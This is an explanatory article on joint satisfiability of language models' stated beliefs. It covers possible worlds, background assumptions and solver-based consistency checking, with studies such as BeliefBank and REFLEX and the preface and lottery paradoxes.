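# Can an AI system's stated beliefs all be true together?

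## What it means for stated beliefs to be jointly satisfiable

A set of claims is jointly satisfiable if there is at least one way the world could be that makes every claim in the set true. Logicians apply this notion to axioms and formulas. In recent years, researchers have also applied it to the answers of language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model answers thousands of questions for different people in separate conversations, and normally nothing compares those answers with one another. If each answer is treated as a claim, one can ask whether all the claims could be true together. That question often has a definite answer even when nobody knows which of the claims are true.

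### Stated beliefs and belief sets

A stated belief is a claim that an AI system affirms when asked about it. If a model answers yes to "Is Ann older than Ben?", then "Ann is older than Ben" is one of its stated beliefs. This definition leaves open whether anything inside the model counts as a belief, because researchers disagree about that. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues that models lack the beliefs and intentions that give a human speaker's words their meaning, because they predict which sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) is likely to come next without knowing that some sequences are questions and others answers. *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (2021) deliberately uses the word "belief" and measures whether outputs have the structure expected of beliefs, for example whether they stayed the same under paraphrase, and whether changing one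 belief correctly changed the beliefs that follow from it. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, found that highly capable models can usefully be described as holding beliefs, and that an inferred belief generally predicts a model's outputs better the more capable the model is.

One can check whether stated beliefs are jointly satisfiable without settling this dispute, just as a reader can check whether two newspaper articles contradict each other without deciding whether the newspaper has a mind.

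A belief set is a collection of stated beliefs tested together. It might contain three answers about one family or ten thousand answers about geography, and the test result applies only to that set. Adding a claim can make a satisfiable set unsatisfiable, but never the reverse, because any world where every claim in the larger set is true also makes every claim in the original set true.

### Possible worlds

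The "ways the world could be" in the definition are what philosophers call possible worlds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Varieties of Modality* (2012) describes them as maximally specific ways the world could have been. This means that for every statement, either it or its negation is true in a given possible world. A novel is not this specific, because it leaves open details such as what the hero's grandmother had for breakfast. The actual world is one possible world among many. In a test, a tester can ignore most of the detail in a possible world. If the claims concern only three people's ages, the tester can represent a world by three numbers.

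A belief set $B = \{b_1, \dots, b_n\}$ is jointly satisfiable if there is a world $w$ in which every $b_i$ is true. This condition is stronger than requiring each belief to be possible, which means only that each $b_i$ is true in some world, and that world could differ from one belief to the next.

Three stated beliefs show the difference:

- Ann is older than Ben.
- Ben is older than Cal.
- Cal is older than Ann.

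The statements "Ann is older than Ben", "Ben is older than Cal" and "Cal is older than Ann" can't all be true, but any two of them can. If Ann is 50, Ben 40 and Cal 30, the first two are true, and reassigning the same ages can make either of the other pairs true. All three can't be true because the first two together imply that Ann is older than Cal, which contradicts the third.

So checking a belief set two claims at a time is not enough, and in larger sets the conflict may involve far more than three claims. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) discusses a family of such cases called Tseitin formulas. A small example has three claims: exactly one of Ann and Ben is at home, exactly one of Ben and Cal is at home, and exactly one of Cal and Ann is at home. If all three were true, adding up the number of people at home in each claim would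 give three. But each person appears in two claims, so everyone at home is counted twice and the total must be even. The three claims therefore cannot all be true. In larger versions, any small group of claims can be true together even though the whole set cannot. The same paper reports that language models are good at spotting small, local conflicts but struggle with those that emerge only from many constraints at once.

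### Rules that the sentences leave out

The argument in the age example relied on facts about ages that none of the three sentences contains. A program that checks formulas treats "older than" as a label that can stand for any relation between people. If it stands for "sits immediately to the left of" at a round table for three, all three formulas are true. Logicians call such a choice of objects and relations an interpretation. The set is therefore satisfiable as far as logic alone is concerned.

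The beliefs conflict once the tester adds two background assumptions: nobody is older than themselves, and if x is older than y and y is older than z, then x is older than z. Since Ann is older than Ben and Ben is older than Cal, Ann is older than Cal. Cal is also older than Ann, so Ann is older than herself, which the first assumption rules out. The contradiction requires both assumptions. With only the first, the round table still makes all the beliefs true. With only the second, they are all true if the relation holds between everybody and everybody, including each person and themselves.

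Background assumptions are the rules and facts that a tester adds to a belief set before testing it. *Notes to Varieties of Modality* (Kment, 2017) explains that judging what is necessary relative to a class of propositions is equivalent to considering only the worlds where those propositions are all true. Each new rule excludes some worlds, and a belief set fails the test when its beliefs are not all true together in any of the remaining worlds.

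The derivation of "Ann is older than Ann" moved from sentence to sentence by rules of inference, without assigning anyone an age. A set of sentences is syntactically consistent if no such derivation leads from it to a contradiction, meaning a sentence together with its negation. In first-order logic, the standard logic of "and", "not", "all" and "some", a set is syntactically consistent exactly when it is satisfiable. Sound rules never derive a contradiction from claims that some interpretation makes true, and by Gödel's completeness theorem of 1930, every set from which no contradiction can be derived has such an interpretation. In stronger systems, such as second-order logic, syntactic consistency and satisfiability can differ.

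Beliefs can sound absurd together and still be jointly satisfiable. *Assertion and Belief* (2026), a study of language models and a puzzle that goes back to the philosopher G. E. Moore, uses test sentences in which a speaker, Robin, asserts something and immediately takes it back. "It is raining, but it isn't" is a contradiction, so it is true in no world. "It is raining, but I don't believe that" sounds absurd whoever says it, but it is true of Robin in any world where it is raining and Robin does not believe it is. A tester who judged belief sets by how strange they sound would therefore fail some that are satisfiable.

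### Logical, metaphysical and physical possibility

Which worlds count as possible is partly the tester's choice, and philosophers distinguish several standards.

Logical possibility is the most permissive kind, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines as consistency with the laws of logic. "It is raining and it is not raining" is logically impossible. The three claims about Ann, Ben and Cal are logically possible together, because the rules for "older than" come from the meaning of the words and not from the laws of logic. The PhilPapers summary on *nomological necessity* classes truths of this kind, such as that bachelors are unmarried, separately as conceptual necessities.

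Metaphysical possibility is narrower because it rules out whatever conflicts with the natures of things. The standard example is Saul Kripke's claim that water could not have been anything but H2O. On Kripke's view, the word "water" refers to the same stuff in every possible world, so if a world's lakes held some other clear, drinkable liquid, they would not contain water. Chemists had to discover water's composition by experiment, so its necessity does not consist in our being able to know it by reasoning alone. McGinn, in *Metaphysical Necessity Reexamined*, quotes Kripke as saying that this notion of necessity is one "not of epistemology but of metaphysics". Nathan Salmón uses the parallel case of gold to contrast metaphysical necessity with logic. Even if gold must have atomic number 79, supposing that it does not is logically consistent.

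Physical possibility also requires consistency with the laws of nature. Suppose a model states that a probe left Earth in 2100 and reached a star forty light years away in 2105. These claims are logically consistent, and they conflict only given the law that nothing travels faster than light. Many philosophers think that such laws could have been different, which would make the probe's journey metaphysically possible but physically impossible. Some hold instead that the laws are as necessary as the composition of water.

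A tester does not have to resolve that quarrel. For testing purposes, the standards differ only in whether the background contains logic alone, logic and the natures of things, or both of those and the laws of physics. The tester has to say which standard applies, since whether the model with the probe passes depends on it.

### What truth guarantees, and what it does not

The stated beliefs "Paris is the capital of Italy" and "Rome is the capital of France" are both false, but they could both have been true if the history of the two countries had gone differently. A set of stated beliefs can therefore be jointly satisfiable even if every belief in it is false.

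If a set of claims is not satisfiable, at least one of them must be false. This is because the actual world is a possible world, so if all the claims were true, there would be a possible world that makes them all true, and the set would be satisfiable. We can therefore be certain, without looking up any birth dates, that a model which affirms all three claims about Ann, Ben and Cal has affirmed a falsehood. The argument does not show which claims are false. One or two are false if the three people have different ages, and all three are false if they were all born at the same moment. The argument also relies on the background assumptions. If one of those is false, the model's claims may all be true.

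Satisfiability is thus a much weaker requirement than truth, which is what people ordinarily want from a belief. *Are language models rational?* (2024) compares imagining that one is the head chef of a French restaurant with believing it. Being false is enough to make the belief defective, but not the imagining.

Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan (2026) applied this definition to language models' answers in *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning*. They wrote 390 case files, each a set of premises about something like a meeting schedule or a diagnosis, and tested models on sets of about five related questions. For each question, a model had to say whether the premises entail a statement, contradict it or leave its truth unknown. "Entailed" commits the model to the statement, "contradicted" to its negation, and "unknown" to nothing. A set of answers passes if its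 commitments are jointly satisfiable with the premises. Five models that answered each question separately labelled 74 to 80 per cent of statements correctly, but only 46 to 56 per cent of their answer sets passed.

In this experiment, an answer counts as right if it agrees with the case file, which need not describe anything real. The models' answers were also translated into logic automatically, and the translation was faulty in 8 of the 100 cases that the team checked. Even so, the gap is large. Many of the satisfiable sets also very likely contained wrong answers. If mistakes were independent, the model with 80 per cent accuracy would get all five questions right only about a third of the time ($0.8^5 \approx 0.33$), but 56 per cent of its answer sets were satisfiable. This comparison is rough because mistakes probably cluster to some degree.

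### Giving the same answer twice

Much of the research on "consistency" in language models concerns properties other than joint satisfiability. *Consistency in Language Models* (Novikova, Anderson et al., 2025) surveys the field and finds no common definition, and some definitions that contradict each other. One kind, logical consistency, is closely related to joint satisfiability. It requires, for instance, that a model give opposite verdicts on a sentence and its negation. Another very common notion, semantic consistency, requires a model to give the same answer to two questions that mean the same thing.

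Models often answer the same question differently when it is reworded. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions in six wordings each, and on average 70 to 85 per cent of the questions got the same answer in every wording. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) let 13 models answer freely. The newest were GPT-4.1 and the Qwen 3 family, which today's leading systems have long since overtaken. Rewording typically changed overall accuracy by no more than 5 percentage points, but up to 47 per cent of the groups of equivalent questions drew conflicting results.

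A model can give stable answers under rewording and still hold beliefs that cannot all be true. It could affirm in every wording tried that Ann is older than Ben, Ben is older than Cal, and Cal is older than Ann, and get a perfect score for stability. An unstable model, in turn, need not contradict itself. On factual questions, Faghih and colleagues graded answers as correct, incorrect or not attempted, and counted a group as conflicting if its answers received more than one grade. A model that answers one wording correctly and declines to answer another is counted as conflicting, though declining contradicts nothing. Two different wrong birth years for the same person would both be graded "incorrect" and count as agreement. A model does contradict itself when it says yes to "Is Ann older than Ben?" and no to "Was Ann born before Ben?", provided that the tester puts both answers into the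 belief set.

*Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?* (2026) measured how inconsistent models' answers were between a claim and its complement, and between matched paraphrases. The inconsistency between claim and complement was larger for every model, with or without evidence in the prompt, so testing only paraphrases would have underestimated the problem. Most pairs of answers were still consistent. When the prompt included evidence, for example, a Qwen model's answers were exactly consistent in 215 of 288 cases.

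"Self-consistency" is also a misleading name. In this technique, a model works through one question many times and the most frequent answer is kept. When Salla and colleagues applied it with 20 attempts per question, accuracy rose to between 80 and 86 per cent, but only 53 to 63 per cent of answer sets were satisfiable. Voting on each question separately can even create a contradiction that no single attempt contains. Suppose a model ranks our three people from oldest to youngest three times: Ann, Ben, Cal; then Ben, Cal, Ann; then Cal, Ann, Ben. Each ranking is possible. But two of the three have Ann older than Ben, two have Ben older than Cal, and two have Cal older than Ann, so the three majority answers cannot all be true together.

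### Four views on what to test

People who accept all these definitions can still disagree about how to examine a model's stated beliefs. The approach closest to the definitions is to translate the beliefs into formulas and run a solver, a program that decides whether formulas are jointly satisfiable. Others would treat beliefs as matters of degree and test whether the model's levels of confidence fit together as probabilities. A third group would check each belief against the world because, as in the example of Paris and Rome, false beliefs can be compatible with one another. Sceptics deny that there is a single belief set to test, either because a model's answers change with wording and setting or because those answers don't express beliefs at all.

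## The case for testing beliefs with a logic solver

A set of beliefs is jointly satisfiable if at least one possible world makes every claim true. A solver searches for such a world using formulas that represent the claims. Engineers already use solvers to look for faults in chip designs and software, and the main reason to use them on a language model's stated beliefs is that their results are exact. If the formulas are satisfiable, the solver returns a world in which all of them are true, and anyone can check that world by hand. If they are not, the solver has ruled out every world that the formulas can describe, including worlds that no human tester would have thought of. The result applies to the model's answers only if the formulas translate them correctly.

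Asking a language model for the verdict gives up this exactness. *The Tell-Tale Trace* (2026) examined how some older Llama and OLMo models judged logical formulas. When they failed on an unsatisfiable formula, they nearly always claimed that it was satisfiable. In one comparison, Llama3-70B correctly judged 53 per cent of the satisfiable formulas and only 16 per cent of the unsatisfiable ones. In its failed attempts, it often checked individual assignments but seldom searched for a contradiction. Checking assignments proves a formula unsatisfiable only if every possible assignment is checked and fails. Newer models probably do better, but a good score on such formulas still doesn't guarantee a correct verdict on the next one.

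A solver can also find contradictions without an answer key. In *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*, Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025) asked 12 models to order every pair of items in sets of 20 by time. They drew each answer as an arrow from the item judged earlier to the one judged later, so that a loop of arrows was a contradiction. Without using the real dates, they then estimated how many arrows they would have to remove to get rid of all loops. On one set, the estimate was 4.2 per cent of the arrows for GPT-4o, equivalent to 8 of the 190 comparisons, and 23 per cent for the much smaller Qwen2-7B.

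A tester who has an answer key but checks only accuracy could still miss contradictions. For *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, Gu and Chen (2026) wrote 350 families of five questions. The questions in each family restate one another, for example by turning "if P, then Q" into "if not Q, then not P". GPT-5.4-mini answered 98.9 per cent of the original questions correctly but gave consistent answers across the whole family in only 60.3 per cent of cases. More reasoning effort raised that to 85.4 per cent.

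Finally, a solver can name the claims that clash, which tells the tester where to look for the falsehood.

### From answers to a verdict

Suppose a model is asked in four separate conversations whether Ann is older than Ben, Ben is older than Cal, Cal is older than Ann, and Dan is older than Ann, and it says yes each time. This step, the elicitation, gives a belief set of four claims. If the model had said no to the first question, the set would instead include the claim "Ann is not older than Ben", which allows for the two being the same age.

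Next the tester formalises the claims. A SAT solver works with variables that are either true or false, so each ordered pair of people gets a variable. For example, $x_{AB}$ stands for "Ann is older than Ben". The belief set becomes $x_{AB}$, $x_{BC}$, $x_{CA}$ and $x_{DA}$. Nothing connects these variables yet, so a solver could make all four true.

The background assumptions connect them. Applied to particular people, the assumption that "older than" carries over from one pair to the next includes

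$$x_{AB} \land x_{BC} \to x_{AC} \qquad \text{and} \qquad x_{AC} \land x_{CA} \to x_{AA},$$

and the assumption that nobody is older than themselves includes $\neg x_{AA}$. For four people, there are 64 formulas of the first kind and four of the second, which a short script can write out. An SMT solver, which can also handle numbers, allows a shorter version: the tester lets $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ be the four ages and enters $a > b$, $b > c$, $c > a$ and $d > a$. The background assumptions are still there, since they hold for ">" and the solver has the rules for ">" built in.

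In this example, the SAT solver must make $x_{AB}$ and $x_{BC}$ true because both are in the belief set. That forces $x_{AC}$ to be true, and $x_{AC}$ together with $x_{CA}$ forces $x_{AA}$ to be true, which $\neg x_{AA}$ forbids. Every step was forced, so there is no other assignment to try, and the solver returns "unsatisfiable". In harder cases it has to guess a value, follow the consequences, and go back if they lead to a contradiction. If the model had denied that Cal is older than Ann, the SMT solver would have returned a satisfying world, perhaps one where Dan is 60, Ann 50, Ben 40 and Cal 30.

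Many solvers can return a conflict set along with a verdict of "unsatisfiable". This is a subset of the claims that is contradictory on its own. *LTLGuard* (2026), a paper on checking formal specifications of how systems behave over time, points out that users benefit from both a satisfying example, which shows how the formulas can be true together, and a conflict set, which shows why they can't.

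A conflict set is minimal if removing any one of its claims would make the rest satisfiable. One way to find a minimal set is to leave out one claim at a time and run the solver again. Without "Dan is older than Ann", our set is still unsatisfiable, so the conflict doesn't need that claim. Without "Ann is older than Ben", the remaining claims are satisfiable, so that claim has to stay. The two claims about Cal have to stay for the same reason. The minimal set is therefore the three claims about Ann, Ben and Cal.

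Finding a conflict among thousands of claims by leaving out one at a time would be slow. He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets*, use an algorithm called QuickXplain, which repeatedly splits the set in two. The number of checks it needs grows in proportion to $k \log n$, where $k$ is the size of the conflict and $n$ is the number of claims. They use a language model to judge consistency because they think building a symbolic checker for open-ended claims is often impractical, but the search works the same way with a solver.

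The last step is to repair the belief set with as few changes as possible. In our example, giving up any one of the three claims is enough. But conflicts can overlap. If the model also says that Ben is older than Dan, there is a second conflict, because Ann would be older than Ben, Ben older than Dan, and Dan older than Ann. Giving up "Ann is older than Ben" resolves both conflicts, but giving up "Cal is older than Ann" resolves only the first. In general, a repair must remove at least one claim from every minimal conflict set. Computer scientists call these removed claims a hitting set, and removing the smallest hitting set repairs the beliefs with the fewest changes.

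Sometimes the error is in the formalisation. *From Errors to Proofs* (2026) describes a system in which a language model translates a problem into formulas. If the formulas are unsatisfiable, the model gets back a minimal set of conflicting formulas to compare with the original text.

### Choosing which belief to give up

Counting changes doesn't tell us which of the three claims about Ann, Ben and Cal to give up, since giving up any one of them is enough. Weighted MaxSAT breaks such ties by giving each claim a weight and looking for the truth values that minimize the total weight of the violated claims. *Reliable Reasoning with Large Language Models via Preference-Based Maximum Satisfiability* (2026) distinguishes hard formulas, which every solution must satisfy, from soft ones, which a solution can violate by adding their weight to the total.

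Suppose the model's confidence is 0.9 that Ann is older than Ben, 0.8 that Ben is older than Cal, and 0.6 that Cal is older than Ann. We use these numbers as weights and make the background assumptions hard. Three claims can be true or false in eight combinations:

| Ann older than Ben (0.9) | Ben older than Cal (0.8) | Cal older than Ann (0.6) | Total weight violated |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | not allowed |
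| true | true | false | 0.6 |
| true | false | true | 0.8 |
| false | true | true | 0.9 |
| true | false | false | 1.4 |
| false | true | false | 1.5 |
| false | false | true | 1.7 |
| false | false | false | 2.3 |

The best solution keeps the first two claims and gives up "Cal is older than Ann", for a penalty of 0.6. The last row is allowed because all three people could be the same age, but it gives up every belief.

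The repair that gives up the least total weight may change more beliefs than another repair would. For example, we can bring back the two claims about Dan, with a weight of 0.7 for "Ben is older than Dan" and 0.2 for "Dan is older than Ann". Giving up "Ann is older than Ben", which has a weight of 0.9, would resolve both conflicts. Giving up "Cal is older than Ann" and "Dan is older than Ann" would also resolve both, and their total weight is only 0.8, so that is the MaxSAT solution.

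A tester can also make a background rule soft. In the original example with three people, suppose the penalty is only 0.5 for giving up the whole assumption that "older than" carries over from one pair to the next. Then the solution with the lowest total penalty keeps all three beliefs and gives up that assumption. That would be silly when comparing people's ages, but a lot of useful knowledge consists of rules with exceptions, such as the rule that birds can fly.

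### Repairing a model's answers

In *BeliefBank*, Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2021) applied weighted MaxSAT with soft rules to the answers of Macaw, a question-answering model. They collected 2,612 rules from public databases of general knowledge, such as "if X is a dog, X has a tail" and "if X is a bird, X is not a fish". They applied the rules to 85 kinds of animals and plants to produce 12,525 labelled sentences, which they put to Macaw as yes-or-no questions in ten batches. After each batch, a solver weighed Macaw's confidence in its answers against the rules and flipped answers wherever this lowered the total penalty for changed answers and broken rules.

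The system stored the resulting beliefs in the BeliefBank and could use them as context for later questions. For example, Macaw wrongly answered that swallows have gills, but gave the correct answer when the prompt first stated that swallows are not fish.

To measure consistency, the team took the rules whose condition the system believed and counted how often it also believed the conclusion. This is more lenient than joint satisfiability, because a system that breaks one rule in a hundred still scores 99 per cent. They measured accuracy by F1, a score that is high only if a system accepts most true sentences and few false ones. After all ten batches, the results were:

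| System | Consistency (%) | F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Macaw alone | 72.5 | 69.3 |
| With relevant beliefs as context | 81.0 | 79.5 |
| With the solver | 96.0 | 85.8 |
| With both | 97.0 | 86.6 |

Macaw's typical mistake was to answer yes too often. It accepted about 98 per cent of the true sentences, but only about 54 per cent of the sentences it accepted were true, and it even accepted that a poodle is a bathroom. Rules that make categories exclude one another are good at catching such mistakes. For example, Macaw accepted that a pine is both a plant and a vertebrate. Rejecting the claim that it is a plant would have conflicted with several other answers, such as that a pine is a tree, so the solver rejected the claim that it is a vertebrate. Sometimes the solver overturned a correct answer in the same way. Macaw correctly answered that a rat is not a cat, but it also accepted that rats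 catch mice and have tails, and several weak rules linking such traits to cats together outweighed the correct answer.

The rise in accuracy is impressive, but the experiment's design favoured the solver. The team chose the rule weights that gave the best F1 on 1,072 labelled facts, so the repair relied on labelled answers, even though detecting a contradiction doesn't need them. They also labelled only some of the test sentences by hand and derived the other labels from the rules, so making Macaw's answers obey those rules was likely to bring them closer to the labels.

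BeliefBank needed people to supply the rules. In *Language Models with Rationality* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2023), much of the same team presented REFLEX, a system that gets most of its rules from the model itself. For each option in a multiple-choice question, REFLEX prompts the model for statements that would together imply that option. It then prompts the model to judge whether each statement is true and whether the statements imply the option, and repeats the process for the statements themselves. It also adds the negation of each statement, with a soft rule that exactly one of the two should be true. These steps produce a graph of beliefs and reasons with an average of more than 350 nodes per question. A MaxSAT solver then looks for the changes with the lowest total penalty that would make the graph consistent.

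One question was about what happens when you heat ice. The model believed that heating ice makes it melt, that melting results in a puddle, and that these two statements imply that heating ice will leave a puddle. Yet it denied that heating ice will leave a puddle, which was the correct answer. The solver flipped that denial to acceptance.

On three sets of questions, REFLEX raised consistency from 86–88 per cent to about 96 per cent. Accuracy hardly changed, going from 79.4 to 79.9 per cent, from 74.0 to 75.0, and from 80.2 to 80.0. The results probably differed from BeliefBank's because BeliefBank's rules brought in outside knowledge, while REFLEX worked mostly with the model's own beliefs, including its mistakes. In one case, the model correctly denied that river deltas could always provide fresh water, but the solver overturned this because the model was sure that deltas are water reservoirs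 and that water reservoirs could always provide fresh water. Of 50 questions that REFLEX got wrong, the team attributed about 30 per cent to false beliefs that the solver had not corrected and another 30 per cent to missing rules. REFLEX did provide an explanation for each answer, because the repaired graph shows which beliefs support it.

### Training on logical rules

Both of these systems left the language model unchanged and corrected its answers afterwards. Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2025), in *Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration*, instead trained models to obey the rules, so that no solver has to run when the model answers. Their training penalises a model according to how much probability it gives to breaking a rule. Take the rule that if a daffodil is a flower, it is mortal. Let $p_1$ be the probability that the model says yes to "Is a daffodil a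 flower?" and $p_2$ the probability that it says yes to "Is a daffodil mortal?". The only way to break the rule is to accept the first claim and reject the second, so if the two answers are independent,

$$\Pr(\text{rule holds}) = 1 - p_1(1 - p_2), \qquad \text{loss} = -\log \Pr(\text{rule holds}).$$

With $p_1 = 0.9$ and $p_2 = 0.5$, the rule holds with probability 0.55. Raising $p_2$ to 0.9 brings this to 0.91. Lowering $p_1$ to 0.1 instead brings it to 0.95, so a model can learn to obey the rule by denying that daffodils are flowers. The researchers therefore also used a version of the rule that fixes the first claim at its known truth value, so this kind of training needs some labelled facts.

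Training Macaw with logical rules on a small part of the BeliefBank data raised its consistency on implications from 0.83 to 0.99 and its F1 from 0.81 to 0.96. An earlier system that corrected Macaw's answers with a MaxSAT solver got 0.91 on both. Ordinary training on the same facts, without the rules, lowered F1 to 0.03, because most of the facts were labelled false and the model learned to reject almost everything. The rules helped most when labels were scarce, since ordinary training did just as well when it had many more labelled facts.

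Training a model on one kind of logical rule can also make it worse at following another. When Calanzone and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on implications alone, its F1 score on facts rose from 0.27 to 0.98, but the share of cases in which it gave opposite verdicts on a sentence and its negation fell from 34 to 1 per cent. Training on implications and negations together raised that share to 82 per cent, with an F1 of 0.75.

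There is a further catch in reading scores like these, which is that some rules are easy to obey by luck. If we decide the truth of two claims by tossing coins, an implication between them holds in three of the four possible outcomes. Our three claims about Ann, Ben and Cal are compatible in seven of eight. Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints*, correct for this by asking how much of the possible improvement over chance a model achieves:

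$$\rho = \frac{\text{score} - \text{chance}}{1 - \text{chance}}.$$

Chance alone satisfies an implication with probability 0.75, so a model that satisfies one with probability 0.80 has a $\rho$ of only 0.2. The consistency measure in BeliefBank and REFLEX is less inflated by chance because it leaves out rules whose condition the model rejects.

### The case-file study

The experiments described so far were about general knowledge. Salla and colleagues, whose baseline results came up earlier, tested answers against the premises of case files. Of the 390 files, 120 were relational puzzles, 100 were about times and capacities, 80 were about policies, and 90 deliberately left something undetermined. The study used 2,450 sets of questions.

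As a model answers, the test builds up what the researchers call a belief state. Let $\phi(P)$ be the premises of the case file written as formulas, and let $\psi(q_i, a_i)$ be what answer $a_i$ to question $q_i$ commits the model to. After $t$ answers, the belief state is

$$\mathcal{B}_t = \phi(P) \land \bigwedge_{i=1}^{t} \psi(q_i, a_i).$$

An answer of "unknown" adds nothing to the belief set. A new contradiction arises at step $t$ if $\mathcal{B}_{t-1}$ is satisfiable and $\mathcal{B}_t$ is not. In a scheduling problem, for example, a model might agree that meetings A and B can overlap and later agree that every overlap respects the room's capacity, although the premises imply that A and B together would exceed it.

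Besides the share of satisfiable sets, the study uses three more detailed measures. Prefix consistency is the share of steps at which the belief state is still satisfiable, so a set of five answers that first becomes unsatisfiable at the fourth scores 0.6. Contradiction density is the share of steps at which a new contradiction arises. Revision cost is the number of answers that have to change to make the set satisfiable again.

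The researchers then tried to repair the contradictions. After each answer, a solver checked the belief state. If it was unsatisfiable, the model received the conflict set and proposed a revision, and the system chose revisions that retracted as few earlier answers as possible. After two failed attempts, the latest answer became "unknown". They ran lighter tests on eight models with openly available weights and the full set of methods on five of them:

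| Model | Satisfiable sets: no solver | With checking | With checking and repair | Accuracy: no solver → repair | Revision cost: no solver → repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.56 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.80 → 0.85 | 1.9 → 0.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.52 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.78 → 0.83 | 2.1 → 0.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.55 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.79 → 0.83 | 1.9 → 0.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.76 → 0.81 | 2.2 → 0.5 |
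| Mixtral-8x22B | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.74 → 0.79 | 2.6 → 0.7 |

The rise from 0.56 to 0.94 in the researchers' abstract is for DeepSeek-R1, the best of the five models. The average rose from 0.52 to 0.91. Some rise was to be expected, since the repair directly targeted the property being measured. It is more interesting that accuracy also rose by four or five points.

Most of the gain in the study came from detecting contradictions, and a smaller part came from showing the model which claims clashed. Checking alone, with "unknown" as the fallback, raised the average share of satisfiable sets to 0.84. The share reached 0.88 when the model could try again without seeing the conflict set, and 0.91 when it could see it.

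These results are about a model's answers about premises it was given. If a case file states that Ann is older than Ben, a model that labels this "entailed" has read the file correctly, but the label doesn't show what the model would say about Ann in another conversation. The study therefore does not test whether a model's general beliefs about the world can all be true together.

The researchers also give conflicting accounts of how thoroughly they checked the correct labels. They write in one place that solvers verified all of them, but in another that they ran solvers on a sample of 50 of the 390 case files and relied on agreement between human annotators for the other 340. The solvers confirmed the human labels in all 50. Errors in the remaining labels would affect the accuracy figures but not the satisfiability check, which compares answers with the premises rather than the labels.

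### Could a model pass by answering "unknown"?

If a model answered "unknown" to every question, its belief state would contain only the premises. As long as these were satisfiable, the model would get a perfect score for consistency while being useless. The solver could therefore have improved consistency mainly by making the models answer "unknown" more often.

Salla and colleagues reply that the share of "unknown" answers stayed between 17 and 19 per cent and changed by less than one percentage point. In the lighter tests, their table shows a slightly wider range, from 16 to 19 per cent. DeepSeek-R1 answered "unknown" 18 per cent of the time without the solver, 19 per cent with checking, and 18 per cent with checking and repair. The figures for Qwen2.5-72B were 17, 17 and 16 per cent.

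These numbers are hard to reconcile with how checking works. In the same tests, checking raised DeepSeek-R1's share of satisfiable sets from 0.62 to 0.92. Making a set satisfiable requires changing at least one of its roughly five answers. If all those answers became "unknown", the share of "unknown" answers should have risen by about six points, unless other answers changed from "unknown" to something else. The researchers write that in the underspecified cases the method helped mainly by turning overconfident answers into "unknown".

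The accuracy results are a better answer to the objection. "Unknown" is marked wrong whenever the premises settle the question, so a model that had only become more evasive would have lost accuracy, but all five models gained accuracy. The researchers also calculated an F1 score for "unknown", which rises when a model gives that answer to questions the premises leave open and falls when it gives it to other questions. With checking and repair, this score rose for every model, for example from 0.60 to 0.66 for DeepSeek-R1.

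## The case for testing beliefs as probabilities

A solver works with claims that are either in the belief set or out of it. If a model is 99 per cent sure of each of a hundred claims, the tester has to enter all hundred, and the solver treats them as certain. Weighted MaxSAT uses the model's confidence only to choose which belief to give up once there is a conflict. People who would rather test beliefs as probabilities argue that a conflict is not always a fault, because a perfectly reasonable believer can hold beliefs that cannot all be true together, and can even know it.

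### The preface and the lottery

The best-known example comes from *The Paradox of the Preface* (Makinson, 1965), which quotes the mathematician R. L. Wilder. In the preface to a textbook, Wilder thanks his colleagues and adds that they are not to blame for its errors. The book's 1982 reprint had three pages of errata, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes*. Suppose a careful author writes a book that makes the statements $s_1, \dots, s_n$. He believes each of them, or he would have taken it out. But if readers have sent him corrections to his earlier books, he has good reason to expect mistakes in the new one, so he also believes that at least one of $s_1, \dots, s_n$ is false. These $n+1$ beliefs can't all be true, as he can see, yet each of them is well supported.

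A language model can get into the same position. Suppose it has answered ten thousand questions about geography, and its answers can all be true together. A tester then asks whether at least one of those answers is false. "Yes" is almost certainly correct, but if the model says so, its stated beliefs can no longer all be true. It would pass a consistency test by saying no, which amounts to claiming that it got all ten thousand questions right.

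Henry Kyburg pointed out a similar problem in 1961. Suppose it is reasonable to believe anything with a probability of at least 0.99, and take a lottery with 100 tickets, exactly one of which wins. Each ticket has a 0.99 probability of losing, so it is reasonable to believe of each one that it will lose. It is also certain that one ticket will win. These 101 beliefs are all reasonable, but they can't all be true. A stricter threshold doesn't help, because a lottery with 1,000 tickets leads to the same result at 0.999.

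Any 100 of the 101 claims can be true together, so the smallest conflict set is the whole set. To repair it, a solver would drop a single claim, say "ticket 37 loses". But the other 100 claims imply that ticket 37 wins, which has a probability of 1 per cent. The repaired set is satisfiable but much less reasonable than the original. The only other way to repair the set by dropping one claim is to give up the certain claim that some ticket wins.

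The same beliefs are coherent when treated as probabilities. Credences are probabilistically coherent if they agree with at least one probability distribution over possible worlds. Here there are 100 worlds, one for each ticket that could win, and the believer's credences agree with the distribution that gives each world a probability of 1/100. "Ticket 37 loses" is true in 99 of the worlds, so its probability is 0.99, and "some ticket wins" is true in all of them, so its probability is 1.

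The author's credences can be coherent too. If a book makes 300 statements, each has a 0.99 probability of being true, and errors are independent, the probability that the book contains no error is $0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$. A coherent author who is 99 per cent sure of each statement would therefore be about 95 per cent sure that at least one is false.

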